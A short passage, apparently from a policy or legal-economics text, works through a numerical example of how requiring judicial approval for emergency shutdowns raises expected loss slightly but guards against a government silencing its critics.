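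Safeguards reduce this danger but can weaken the response. Suppose a judge must approve each emergency shutdown, and the delay lowers later action's chance of success from 100 to 90 percent. In the worked example, this raises the expected loss from preserving capacity and then waiting from 20 to 25, which is still below the 30 from acting now. The increase is probably worth accepting to prevent the government from silencing its critics.
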